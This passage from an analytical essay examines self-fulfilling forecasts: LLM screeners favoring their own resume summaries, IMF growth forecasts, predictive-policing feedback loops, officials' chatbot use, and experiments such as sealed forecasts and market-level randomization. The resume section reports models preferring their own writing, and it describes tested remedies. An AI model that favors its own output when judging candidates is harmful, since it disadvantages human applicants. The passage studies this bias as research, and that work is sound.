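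The larger models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points, after Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences in length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and for how closely each summary matched the rest of the resume. Since there were only two options, a gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed no preference for its own.

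Better writing doesn't seem to fully explain why models prefer their own resume summaries. Human annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators preferred the human ones. But only three annotators judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each. The models had also written their summaries from the full resume, so they could include degrees or skills that the human summary left out. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to polish the human summaries without changing the candidate's qualifications, the preference was weaker but still clear for most models.

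Models had a much weaker preference for their own work when the alternative came from another model. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points and to LLaMA's by 15.5 points. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When quality was measured by human judgments, none of these models showed a significant preference for its own summaries over the others'. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

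Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five human-written resumes competed for four interviews against five versions with summaries written by the screening model. Applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

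### When "use this model for your resume" is good advice

If employers screen resumes with an AI model that favors its own writing, it is good advice to write a resume with that model, even though doing so makes nobody better at the job. Suppose 100 equally able people compete for 40 interviews, and using the model makes an applicant 60% more likely to get one than a rival who doesn't. The first person to use it has about a 64% chance, compared with about 40% for everyone else. Once everyone uses it, each applicant's chance is 40% again, but anyone who stopped would fall to about 25%, so the advice is still right for each applicant even though the group gets no more interviews.

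This advice works because of the screener employers choose, not just because applicants follow it. If applicants were all told to write their own resumes instead, the screener would still prefer AI-written ones. The advice reinforces itself if employers then adapt their standards to the resumes they receive. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the dominant models' style takes over the applicant pool and strengthens those models' advantage.

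A chatbot could also recommend itself to both applicants and employers. If both followed the recommendation, and the chatbot favored its own style, applicants who used it would get more interviews and its advice would look well informed. A rival chatbot that recommended itself could have been equally right. But the results were weak when one model was compared with another, which suggests that using an AI model at all currently matters more than using the same one as the employer. Some of the benefit may also come from better resumes, since Xu and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic writing help made resumes clearer and increased hiring.

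The researchers tested two remedies. The first was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the resume and focus on its content. The second was a majority vote among the screening model and two small LLaMA models with little or no self-preference. The table shows how much the screening model still preferred its own summaries to human ones, in percentage points.

| Screening model | Before | With the instruction | With the vote |
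|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote worked better, but the comparison overstates its benefit. If the other two voters chose at random, the large model's choice would still win three times out of four. That alone would halve the model's self-preference, from 82 points to 41 in GPT-4o's case, but it would also halve the influence of any real difference in quality that the model had detected. Employers who adopt the vote should therefore check whether it still picks the better applicants.

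## Government policy and public forecasts

Governments often compile the statistics that show whether a forecast came true, and their own actions change those statistics. A finance ministry can decide to borrow and spend because of a growth forecast, and police can record more crime on a street because a crime forecast led them to patrol it. If several governments take the same suggestion from an AI model, each could also cite the others' agreement as support for it. There is decent evidence on growth and crime forecasts, but almost none of it involves language models.

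### Growth forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries twice a year. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) cite a survey in which 88% of national authorities called these forecasts their benchmark for judging economic prospects. From 1990 to 2016, the forecasts for the following year overestimated growth by an average of 0.58 percentage points.

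Comparing overoptimistic forecasts with later recessions would prove little, because an unexpected recession makes a forecast too optimistic by definition. Beaudry and Willems avoided this problem by using the IMF's staff rotation. A mission chief leads the team that forecasts a country's growth, and may later move to another country. Chiefs who had been too optimistic about Albania and Thailand, for example, also tended to be too optimistic about Rwanda. A chief's record in other countries therefore helps predict the error in Rwanda's forecast without using any information about Rwanda's economy.

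Overestimating average growth two and three years ahead by one percentage point raised the chance of a recession in the third year by about 8 percentage points, from a base of 25%. This estimate uses both the mission chiefs' records and the team's error one year ahead. A standard test of whether the two measures are valid rejected them in the simplest version (p = 0.037), but not after the researchers controlled for debt, inflation and trade (p = 0.17). Using the mission chiefs' records alone gave a larger, less precise estimate of 14 to 17 points. The researchers found no significant effect in advanced economies, where governments have plenty of other forecasts to consult.

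After a more optimistic IMF forecast, growth was higher for about two years and lower from the fourth year on. Debt seems to be the cause of the later slowdown, since public and private borrowing rose after these forecasts. The IMF may have had good reasons for its optimism, which could explain some of the early boost. Older studies summarized by Beaudry and Willems provide better evidence of a short-run effect. In those studies, economic activity picked up after the publication of initial US output figures that were too high. An optimistic growth forecast can therefore partly fulfill itself at first but lead to lower growth later.

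### Election forecasts

A confident election forecast can make itself wrong if it keeps the favorite's supporters at home. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters favor candidate A and 480 favor B, and a forecast that A will almost certainly win keeps 10% of A's supporters and 2% of B's from voting. B then wins by 470 votes to 468. If the forecast had kept 6% of each group at home, A would still have won.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that forecasts of a candidate's chance of victory made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses enough votes relative to the other, so the finding doesn't show that forecasts have decided real elections.

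Polls may be more self-fulfilling in primaries than in general elections. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that polls can influence voters in many ways when a primary has several similar candidates and no party labels, but that they probably have much less influence in a general election between two parties. In a crowded primary, voters who don't want to waste their vote may abandon candidates who look hopeless and coordinate on the poll leader.

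### Patrols that supply their own evidence

Police mostly discover drug crime where they look for it. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated drug policing in Oakland, California, using PredPol, a crime-forecasting program based on a model of earthquake aftershocks. The program repeatedly sent officers to the same neighborhoods, even though estimated drug use was distributed quite differently across the city.

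Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with an urn of colored balls. Each color stands for a neighborhood and each ball for a recorded crime. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighborhood of that color, and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color. With n balls for a neighborhood and a probability λ of discovering crime on a visit there, the chance that the next new record comes from neighborhood A is

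λ_A n_A / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B)

If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If officers would discover crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, even though a split in proportion to crime would give it only 52.4%. If A and B start with equal numbers of records, B supplies 52.4% of the new ones. Once B has 52.4% of all records, it supplies 54.8% of the next ones, and so on.

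This can take a very long time, however. In this urn, A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so if each neighborhood starts with 100 records, B needs about 3 trillion records before it gets 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts for 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The district that should have received 56.7% of patrols ended up with all of them.

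Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because these records don't depend on where officers go. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the model sends 53.6% of patrols to B instead of 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues also proposed ignoring discovered crimes in proportion to how often officers visit a neighborhood, so if they visit 90% of the time, the program ignores 90% of what they discover there. This restored the right patrol proportions in their simulations, but they warn that it might fail where reporting or discovery doesn't reflect actual crime.

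### What later studies changed

The loop is a greater danger for programs that learn from arrests, but *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that arrests are only one of many inputs to current systems. In a Los Angeles trial from 2011 to 2013, the algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report. Each day, officers in three police divisions got a map with 20 small boxes to patrol. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose the boxes, and officers didn't know which had.

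Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found about twice as many arrests in the map areas an algorithm chose for patrol as in those analysts chose. The algorithm's areas also had more crime, so arrests per crime were no higher. Total arrests in each police division didn't rise, and the racial makeup of those arrested didn't differ significantly.

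At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days, a difference too uncertain to show that the algorithm was better. If patrols do prevent crime, the same forecast can be self-defeating when judged by victims' reports but self-fulfilling when judged by arrests.

The trial is weak evidence against long-run feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial didn't examine where patrols concentrate after long use of the program. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated in the same divisions, so any distortion in the crime records could have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote the trial's main report in 2015, and several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works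 in American Policing*. R Street adds that a randomized trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback in ordinary hot-spot policing too, which sends police to areas with many recent crimes. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods rather than Black ones, so the direction of the bias depends on local records as well as on the program. Using victims' reports instead of arrests doesn't fully remove the bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and co-authors, in which the program predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes.

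### Officials who use chatbots

US officials now use language models in work that affects policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional staff use them to draft speeches, hearing questions and amendments. A staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defense bill. In 2025, Department of Government Efficiency staff asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants counted as diversity programs, which the administration wanted to cut, and limited its answers to 120 characters (Government Executive, 2026).

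The Transportation Department plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and a staffer told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. Officials expect AI to do 80% to 90% of the drafting, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyze public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. If commenters had asked a similar model what to write, an agency could mistake similar AI output for broad public support.

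Direct evidence of self-validating policy advice is much scarcer. All these cases come from one country, and they show that officials used AI, not that it changed their decisions. In none of them did two governments adopt the same model's suggestion, let alone cite each other in support of it.

### The April 2025 tariff formula

The closest case is the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump announced on April 2, 2025. The administration divided the US trade deficit with each country by US imports from it, halved the result, and set a minimum of 10%. If the United States imported $100 billion of goods from a country and exported $40 billion to it, the deficit was $60 billion and the tariff was 30%. The published formula also included two Greek letters for elasticities, but their values, 4 and 0.25, multiply to 1 and make no difference, according to Axios' *How to read the White House's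 tariff formula* (2025).

Users of the social network X soon found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested a version of Trump's tariff formula when asked for an easy way to solve trade deficits. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) called AI the best guess at where the formula came from.

The trade representative's office said it used trade deficits in the tariff formula because calculating the full effect of every country's trade policies was "complex, if not impossible" (Confino, 2025). Officials gave conflicting accounts of who proposed the formula. According to AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), the White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's chairman, Stephen Miran, said someone else in the administration had suggested it, and another adviser, Kevin Hassett, pointed to the trade representative.

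Later reporting suggests that the tariff formula came from the trade adviser Peter Navarro. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports that Navarro urged Trump to adopt either a flat 25% tariff or a formula based on trade deficits. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* reports that Trump personally chose the formula over options that government agencies had prepared, and that it resembled a method Navarro had published during Trump's first term. A 2026 book by New York Times reporters says Trump settled the rates by working through the math with Navarro, according to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*. These accounts explain the formula without a chatbot, though they don't rule out that one was used.

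The resemblance is weak evidence because chatbots and officials could have drawn on the same earlier ideas. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs* makes a similar point, that chatbots imitate text that is common online. The people who tested the chatbots also already knew the answer they were looking for. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports that one of them told ChatGPT to "set a minimum of ten percent."

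Suppose you initially think there is a 20% chance that officials asked a chatbot, and that a chatbot would have given this formula 80% of the time. If officials working without a chatbot would have chosen the formula only 5% of the time, learning that they chose it raises your estimate to 80%. If they would have chosen it 60% of the time, because an influential adviser already favored it, your estimate rises only to 25%. Prompts or drafts from before the announcement would be much stronger evidence. In the case of the humanities grants, a lawsuit revealed that kind of record.

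The four chatbots' agreement did not show that the formula was sound. AEI found that the administration had used 0.25 for the effect of tariffs on import prices, although the study the administration cited supported 0.945, and that this error made the tariffs up to four times too large. ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the method ignored much of how trade works. Trump began changing the rates within a week, according to the list of orders on USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, so there was no clean test of whether the tariffs would close trade deficits.

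### When agreement is valuable in itself

The right technical standard for a country, such as a plug shape or customs form format, depends partly on what other countries choose. Suppose five countries must choose between two standards. Standard A is worth 10 to each country by itself and B is worth 12, and a country gains 3 more for each other country that uses the same standard. If a chatbot recommends A to all five and they all follow, each gets 10 + 4 × 3 = 22. If only one country switched to B, it would get 12, so the advice is right for each of them.

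The shared answer is also better than a split. If three countries chose A and two chose B, the first three would get 16 each and the other two 15 each. But if the chatbot had recommended B, all five would get 24 each. They can't learn this by asking whether any of them regrets following the advice. They would have to compare the standards on their own merits, where B is better by 2.

Agreement doesn't help in the same way with an estimate of how tariffs affect prices. If the true figure is 0.945, a country that uses 0.25 is wrong no matter how many others use it.

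## Experiments that separate accuracy from coordination

Before releasing a model's advice, an evaluator can define what will count as correct and control who will see it. The evaluator can then measure how much of the model's accuracy comes from knowledge and how much comes from people following the advice.

### Choosing an outcome that followers can't move

The simplest precaution is to grade the advice on something its followers can't affect. A recommendation to buy a share implies that the company is worth more than its current price. Next week's price is a poor test, because followers' own orders may have raised it. The company's earnings over the next two years are a better test, since buying its shares doesn't make anyone buy its products. The evaluator should compare those earnings with what analysts expected on the day of the advice, because strong earnings don't show that the share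 was underpriced if its price already reflected them.

Advice can affect even earnings, because a high share price can itself raise them, as it did for Soros's conglomerates. An evaluator might therefore leave out companies that issue new shares during the test. Writing down the outcome, the date and the scoring rule in advance also matters, because otherwise someone can usually find a period over which the advice looks good.

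Some advice has no outcome of this kind. If a chatbot names the bar that will be lively on Friday, it is predicting where people will go, so the evaluator needs an experiment that varies what people are told.

### Sealed forecasts and coin tosses

A *sealed forecast* is one that the evaluator records but shows to nobody until after the outcome. It can't fulfill itself, so its accuracy shows how well the model predicts when nobody can follow its advice. Evaluators can test for coordination with random advice, which contains no information about the outcome. If random advice comes true more often than chance once people see it, they must have made it come true.

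Suppose a chatbot predicts whether each of several hundred small shares will beat the market next month, and half of them do. The evaluator randomly divides the shares into four groups. For two groups the advice stays sealed, and for the other two it goes to the chatbot's users. Within each pair, one group gets the model's genuine forecasts and the other gets coin tosses. These are invented hit rates:

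| | Sealed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 50% | 65% |
| Genuine advice | 56% | 71% |

In this example, genuine advice is 6 points more accurate than random advice, and publishing advice instead of sealing it adds 15 points. Neither effect depends on the other. Published random advice is therefore more accurate than sealed genuine advice. In an ordinary evaluation, evaluators would measure only the 71% accuracy of published genuine advice and attribute the full 21-point gain over chance to the model.

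Publishing forecasts made by coin toss also shows how often the opposite advice would have come true. Suppose 30% of the shares move whichever way the advice predicts, so that either forecast would fulfill itself, and the rest are unaffected. Random advice is then right 30% + 70%/2 = 65% of the time.

A model that outputs "buy" far more often than "sell", as Claude did in Zhang's data, can beat a fair coin without any information about individual shares. If 55% of shares rise and the model outputs "buy" at random 90% of the time, it will be right 54% of the time on average. Instead of using a fair coin as the baseline, the evaluator can shuffle the model's own answers among the shares and measure how often they are right.

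Numerical forecasts allow a gentler version of the experiment. The evaluator publishes the model's estimate with a small fixed amount, say $2, added or subtracted at random. The high and low versions then differ by $4, so if the price ends up $0.80 higher on average after the high ones, the feedback strength ε is 0.80/4, or 0.2. The randomness matters because, according to research reviewed by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, when a forecast is a smooth, fixed function of the data, its effect on the outcome may be impossible to separate from the effect of the data themselves.

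### When the two effects don't add up

There is no particular reason to expect the effects of information and publication to add up as neatly as they do in the table. If 30% of shares move as advised whatever the advice, and genuine forecasts are right about 56% of the others, published genuine advice should score 30% + 0.7 × 56%, or 69.2%. Information then adds 6 points when the advice is sealed but only 4.2 when it is published, because it makes no difference for the shares that follow any advice. In the earlier fund example, even coin tosses had a perfect record, so information would add nothing.

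The effects can also reinforce each other. Suppose published genuine advice scores 80%, and publication adds 24 points to genuine advice but only 15 to random advice, perhaps because professionals trade against the random advice and join in when the advice is sound. The extra 9 points depend on both information and publication, so it would be misleading to attribute a fixed share of the 80% to information.

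The evaluator should therefore report all four hit rates. Comparing the two sealed groups shows whether the model has any predictive skill. The difference between the hit rates of its published and sealed forecasts shows how much its followers contributed to its public record.

### A dating site that showed false scores

The dating site OkCupid ran something close to this experiment on its users. It calculates a "match percentage" for each pair of people, and the percentage predicted which pairs would get along. OkCupid worried that this might happen only because users believed the number, so it showed some pairs a false score (Rudder, 2014, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*).

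OkCupid showed some pairs of users a false match score and measured how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages. Among pairs whose true score was 30%, this happened about 10% of the time when the site showed the true score and 17% when it showed 90% (Malysz, 2016, *OKCupid*). *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (Refinery29, 2014) reports a rate of 16% for pairs whose true score was 90% but who saw 30%. Compared with pairs who had a low score and saw it, being a good match raised the rate by about 6 points and seeing a high score raised it by about 7. Pairs who had a high score and saw it did best.

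Refinery29 concluded that bad matches presented as good ones are more likely to work out than good matches presented as bad ones, but the difference was one percentage point, and Rudder gave no sample sizes. Whether a pair exchanges four messages is also very easy to influence, and whether they are in a relationship a year later would have been a harder test. Since every pair saw some score, the experiment also needed a group whose scores were hidden to show whether high scores encouraged people or low ones put them off.

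### Why withholding advice from individuals fails

OkCupid could randomize pair by pair because a conversation involves only two people, but a share has one price, set by everyone who trades it. For the share worth 100 with a forecast of 110, followers respond four times as strongly as arbitrageurs and push the price to 108. If the evaluator hides the forecast from a random half of the followers, ε falls from 0.8 to two thirds and the price settles at 106.7 for both halves. Comparing the halves would suggest that publication has no effect on the forecast's accuracy, although the half who saw the forecast raised the price by 6.7.

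Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment changes another's outcome. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) explains that when a trial shifts supply or demand enough to move prices, the usual average effect no longer measures what the policy would do.

Trials on individuals can still show whether people are influenced at all. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 4,088 people in the United States, which found that language models substantially influenced their views. The shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier polls where people had deliberated together. This is evidence about the first step of the loop, from answer to user, but it doesn't show what happens when a whole town or market has talked to the same model.

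### Randomizing whole markets

The remedy is to randomly choose which whole groups get the advice, where a group is the setting in which the outcome forms, such as a town, a local labor market or the people trading an asset. Better still, the evaluator can vary the share of people in each group who get it.

A Danish trial varied the share of job seekers in each local labor market who received job-search advice. The public employment agency's website gave them personalized information about vacancies and suitable occupations. Steffen Altmann and his co-authors report in IZA World of Labor that the advice raised recipients' earnings and working hours by more than 5% where fewer than half of job seekers got it. Where more than three quarters got it, recipients did no better than the control group and significantly worse than recipients in the other regions.

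A small pilot would have been misleading here, because it would have shown a gain that disappeared when everyone got the advice. The application data suggest that the advice changed which jobs people competed for. Advice to try a particular occupation was partly self-defeating, because it was good only as long as few people received it.

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) describe a French trial in which they randomized across both sides of the market, about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. The recommendations came from an algorithm that predicts which firms are likely to hire. Job finding rose by 1% for short-term contracts. They report that applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as effective as applications to the average firm.

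An earlier draft, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2020), in *Directing job search*, also found that firms advertised on the website increased their permanent hiring by 4%. If so, the forecast "this firm will hire" made itself slightly more true. I would not put much weight on that number, though

, because the abstract of the 2024 version leaves it out.

In the laboratory, researchers can create as many markets as their budget allows. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) had participants build pricing algorithms and compete in pairs. Access to a language model's advice didn't raise prices by itself. Prices were highest when the design combined nudges against price wars with help in coordinating. Two treatments gave the chatbot different instructions, and prices among participants who consulted it moved in opposite directions, consistent with those instructions. However,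 neither change was significant, and participants chose whether to consult the chatbot.

Testing several levels of exposure matters most when the outcome can change abruptly. In the fund example, trials that gave the "withdraw" advice to 25% or 50% of investors would show no effect, but one that gave it to 60% would cause a run. A straight line through the two lower results would not predict that run.

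### Spillovers and statistical power

Groups in an experiment usually affect each other. If followers sell other shares to buy the recommended ones, the comparison shares fall and the advice seems to have a larger effect than it does. If they also buy index funds, both sets of shares rise and the effect seems smaller than it is. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) gives an example with eight buyers in four pairs. Treating buyer 6 may also change the behavior of buyer 5, the untreated buyer in the same pair, so it is safer to treat or leave out whole pairs. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) offers tests for whether effects have spread between buyers or between sellers.

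Real networks are harder to divide into separate groups. LinkedIn has randomized clusters of connected users since 2019, because people who post react to feedback from all their viewers, whichever version of the feed those viewers see. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that spillover remained high in the second version of the method, with a loss rate of about 20%, and that without further improvements the method would have had too little statistical power to detect some effects.

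Statistical power is a problem because there are few whole markets to study. Suppose an evaluator has 40 towns with 100 forecasts each and publishes the advice in 20 of them. If the hits and misses within a town have a correlation of 0.2, the earlier formula for independent opinions shows that 100 forecasts provide only as much information as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2), or 4.8, independent ones. The standard error of the difference between towns with published advice and towns with sealed advice is then about 7 points, instead of 1.6 if all the forecasts were independent. A true effect of 15 points would be statistically significant a little more than half the time, and one of 6 points would usually go undetected. Testing whether information and publication reinforce each other takes about four times as many towns as measuring either effect with the same precision.

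*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) shows that data from a single market can be enough when there is only one to study, provided the researcher can calculate how each participant affects everyone else through the market's rules. The method could suit a system that assigns places or sets prices by a known procedure. It is less promising for a bank run, where the main uncertainty is what people expect of each other.

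### The ethics of random advice

Publishing advice chosen by coin toss means deliberately giving people bad advice, and they have to believe it for the test to work. Nobody should do this with medical questions or retirement savings. OkCupid told users their correct match scores afterwards, but there was still outrage when the experiment became public, a month after a similar revelation about Facebook.

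A more acceptable version randomizes only among options that the model rates as about equally good, such as two restaurants with the same reviews, so nobody is sent to an option with a much lower rating. But people may be easiest to steer when the options are close, so the result could overstate the effect on other choices. Participants can also agree in advance to receive some random answers without knowing which ones, but they may then be less likely to follow any of the answers.

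Sealing advice, which means recording it without showing it to users, is easier to defend because users only go without it for a while. A company that plans to introduce a feature gradually can randomize the order in which towns receive it and record sealed forecasts for the towns still waiting.

### The trap in sealed forecasts

Nobody can follow a sealed forecast, but people may follow matching advice from other models. Suppose an evaluator seals one model's forecasts while millions of people use similar models. If those models recommend buying an asset and their users push up its price, the sealed recommendation to buy it also proves correct.

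The effect can be large enough to imitate real knowledge. Suppose the published models know nothing, but their followers make their forecasts come true 65% of the time. The sealed model knows nothing either, but agrees with them on 70% of shares. It is right 65% of the time when it agrees and 35% when it disagrees:

0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35% = 56%

The sealed genuine forecasts in the two-by-two table had the same hit rate, which seemed to show 6 points of information. A sealed coin toss would still score 50%, so comparing the two sealed groups doesn't reveal the problem.

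In a sense the model has made a real prediction about what other models' users will do. A short-term trader might find that useful. But the prediction gives no information about the company, and it would stop working if people stopped using those models.

The best check is to repeat the test where no such model is in use, such as in a country where the main chatbots are unavailable or on questions that hardly anyone asks them. The test could also cover a period before chatbots existed, if the model's training data end before that period. If the sealed model's accuracy falls to 50% in these settings, its apparent knowledge probably came from people following such models' advice. Accuracy could also fall because the model has less information about unfamiliar places, so the evaluator should use several settings.

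Researchers can also sort the sealed forecasts by whether they agree with what the popular assistants are telling people. In the example, the hit rate is 65% when they agree and 35% when they disagree. A model with independent knowledge should do better than 35% when it disagrees. Testing the model on outcomes that no model's followers can influence rules out the effect of coordination altogether.

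### Performative power

Researchers have a measure for how much a company can change people's behavior through its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = the maximum over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what they would do under an alternative f, and dist is the distance between the two. The definition takes the maximum over alternatives, so testing any one of them gives a lower bound. If recommending a different restaurant would make 12 of every 100 diners eat somewhere else, performative power over the diners is at least 0.12.

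A company with no performative power cannot steer people's behavior, so it can improve its accuracy only by learning. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power and that two competitors with interchangeable services have none. But the measure covers only what one company can do alone, so it could be low for each of several chatbots even if they jointly move a market by giving the same answer.

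Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in web search. They built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results at random before the page appeared, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. For some searches it swapped the first and second results, for others the first and third, and for others it hid advertisements or shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, almost all on Google.

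The result Google ranked first got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it appeared second. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with shopping boxes, the ads, the boxes and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. An evaluator who graded Google's ranking by whether people click the top result would therefore have approved every order in the experiment. But Google's ranking was also informative, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when placed there. The effect of position was larger for searches with more candidate results, possibly because those results were closer in quality, though this comparison wasn't randomized.

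Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate Google's influence over a whole business by multiplying the effect on clicks by the share of traffic it applies to. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two, and losing that position reduces those clicks by 53% on average. Google can then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

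The participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The method also assumes that one search doesn't affect another. This assumption is reasonable for clicks, which other users can't see, but not for purchases that move a price.

Outsiders can run this kind of experiment without the company's permission, and *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing so on social media. Someone could adapt the technique to change the answers chatbot users see. But a browser extension affects only the people who install it, and 85 people are too few to move the price of a large company's shares. Sealing a chatbot's advice for an entire market would require the cooperation of the company that runs it, and ideally its competitors too.

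## Tests on records already collected

Evaluators who can't control who sees a model's advice may still have records of what it recommended, how many people used it and what happened next. They can use these records to look for coordination, but every pattern that coordination produces has other possible causes.

| Test | What it needs | Pattern that points to coordination | What else could produce it |
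|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Dated advice and exact outage times | Advice comes true less often while users have no access | Good information also reaches prices later |
| Reversal | Outcomes over weeks or months | The outcome moves toward the advice, then back | Overreaction to real news, or a poor benchmark |
| Penetration | One unchanged model, used more in some markets than in others | Accuracy rises with the share of users | People adopt the model where outcomes are easy to predict |
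| Logged predictions | Every forecast, with the facts behind it and the outcome | Similar cases turn out differently after different forecasts | A direct effect of those facts that the analyst has left out |
| Structural | Prices, quantities and a model of demand | Prices too high for sellers acting independently | Hidden costs, or a wrong estimate of demand |

### Outages

An outage can serve as an experiment because its cause, such as a faulty software update, is usually unrelated to which shares are about to rise. It also cuts off advice to the whole market at once. This avoids the problem with hiding advice from only half the followers, which is that both halves face the same price.

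Suppose a chatbot forecasts each morning which small-company shares will be higher at noon, and 58% of its forecasts are right. On days when the chatbot goes offline just after the evaluator has recorded the forecasts, only 51% are right. Hardly anyone could act on the forecasts on those days, so followers' buying may have produced most of the chatbot's usual advantage over guessing.

Well-informed forecasts could show the same drop, because a price reflects good information only once somebody trades on it. Xiaoxue He's finding that volatility fell during ChatGPT outages is ambiguous for this reason. The evaluator can check the outage-day forecasts again a few weeks later, when the effect of any late buying on prices has had time to fade. If 58% of them are right by then, the forecasts probably contained real information.

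When followers switch to rival models during an outage, the measured effect is too small. Suppose followers normally add 1% to a share's price, 40% of them switch to another chatbot during an outage, and half of those get the same recommendation. A fifth of the followers still buy, so the outage reduces the effect by only about 0.8 percentage points. If everyone switched and the rivals always agreed, the outage would have no effect, however strongly chatbots were moving the price together. Outages that hit several chatbot companies at once are therefore more informative.

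Some outages aren't random. A market panic can overload the service with users, and those hours would have been unusual anyway. There are also few outages to study. An evaluator with 21 of them can pick 21 fake outages at similar times of day, measure their "effect", and repeat this a thousand times. The effect of the real outages is convincing only if it is larger than nearly all the fake ones.

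### Reversal

A price change caused by new information should last, while one caused by buying pressure should be temporary. Researchers have long used this difference to study stock tips in the media. For example, Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The “Dartboard” Column*, studied analysts' picks published in the Wall Street Journal's monthly contest column. They found that the recommended shares had abnormal returns of 4% over the two days after publication, and that trading volume doubled. The gain partly reversed within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that naive buying pressure and the analysts' information had both contributed.

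Liang's *Price Pressure* (1999) gave more weight to buying pressure. The two-day gain reversed within 15 days, and people who followed the tips had an average risk-adjusted loss of 3.8% over six months.

The result depends on what counts as a normal return. Suppose an analyst picks a share that has been rising by 0.2% a day, and after the column appears it rises by a more ordinary 0.05% a day. Compared with its earlier growth, it falls short by 0.15% a day, or 3.75% over 25 trading days. This would look like an almost complete reversal of a 4% jump, although the price never fell. Albert and Smaby (1996), in *Market response to analyst recommendations in the “dartboard” column*, estimated normal returns from the period after publication instead of before it, and found a similar jump but no significant reversal. However, their method can hide part of a real reversal, because a slow decline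 after publication would lower the estimated normal return.

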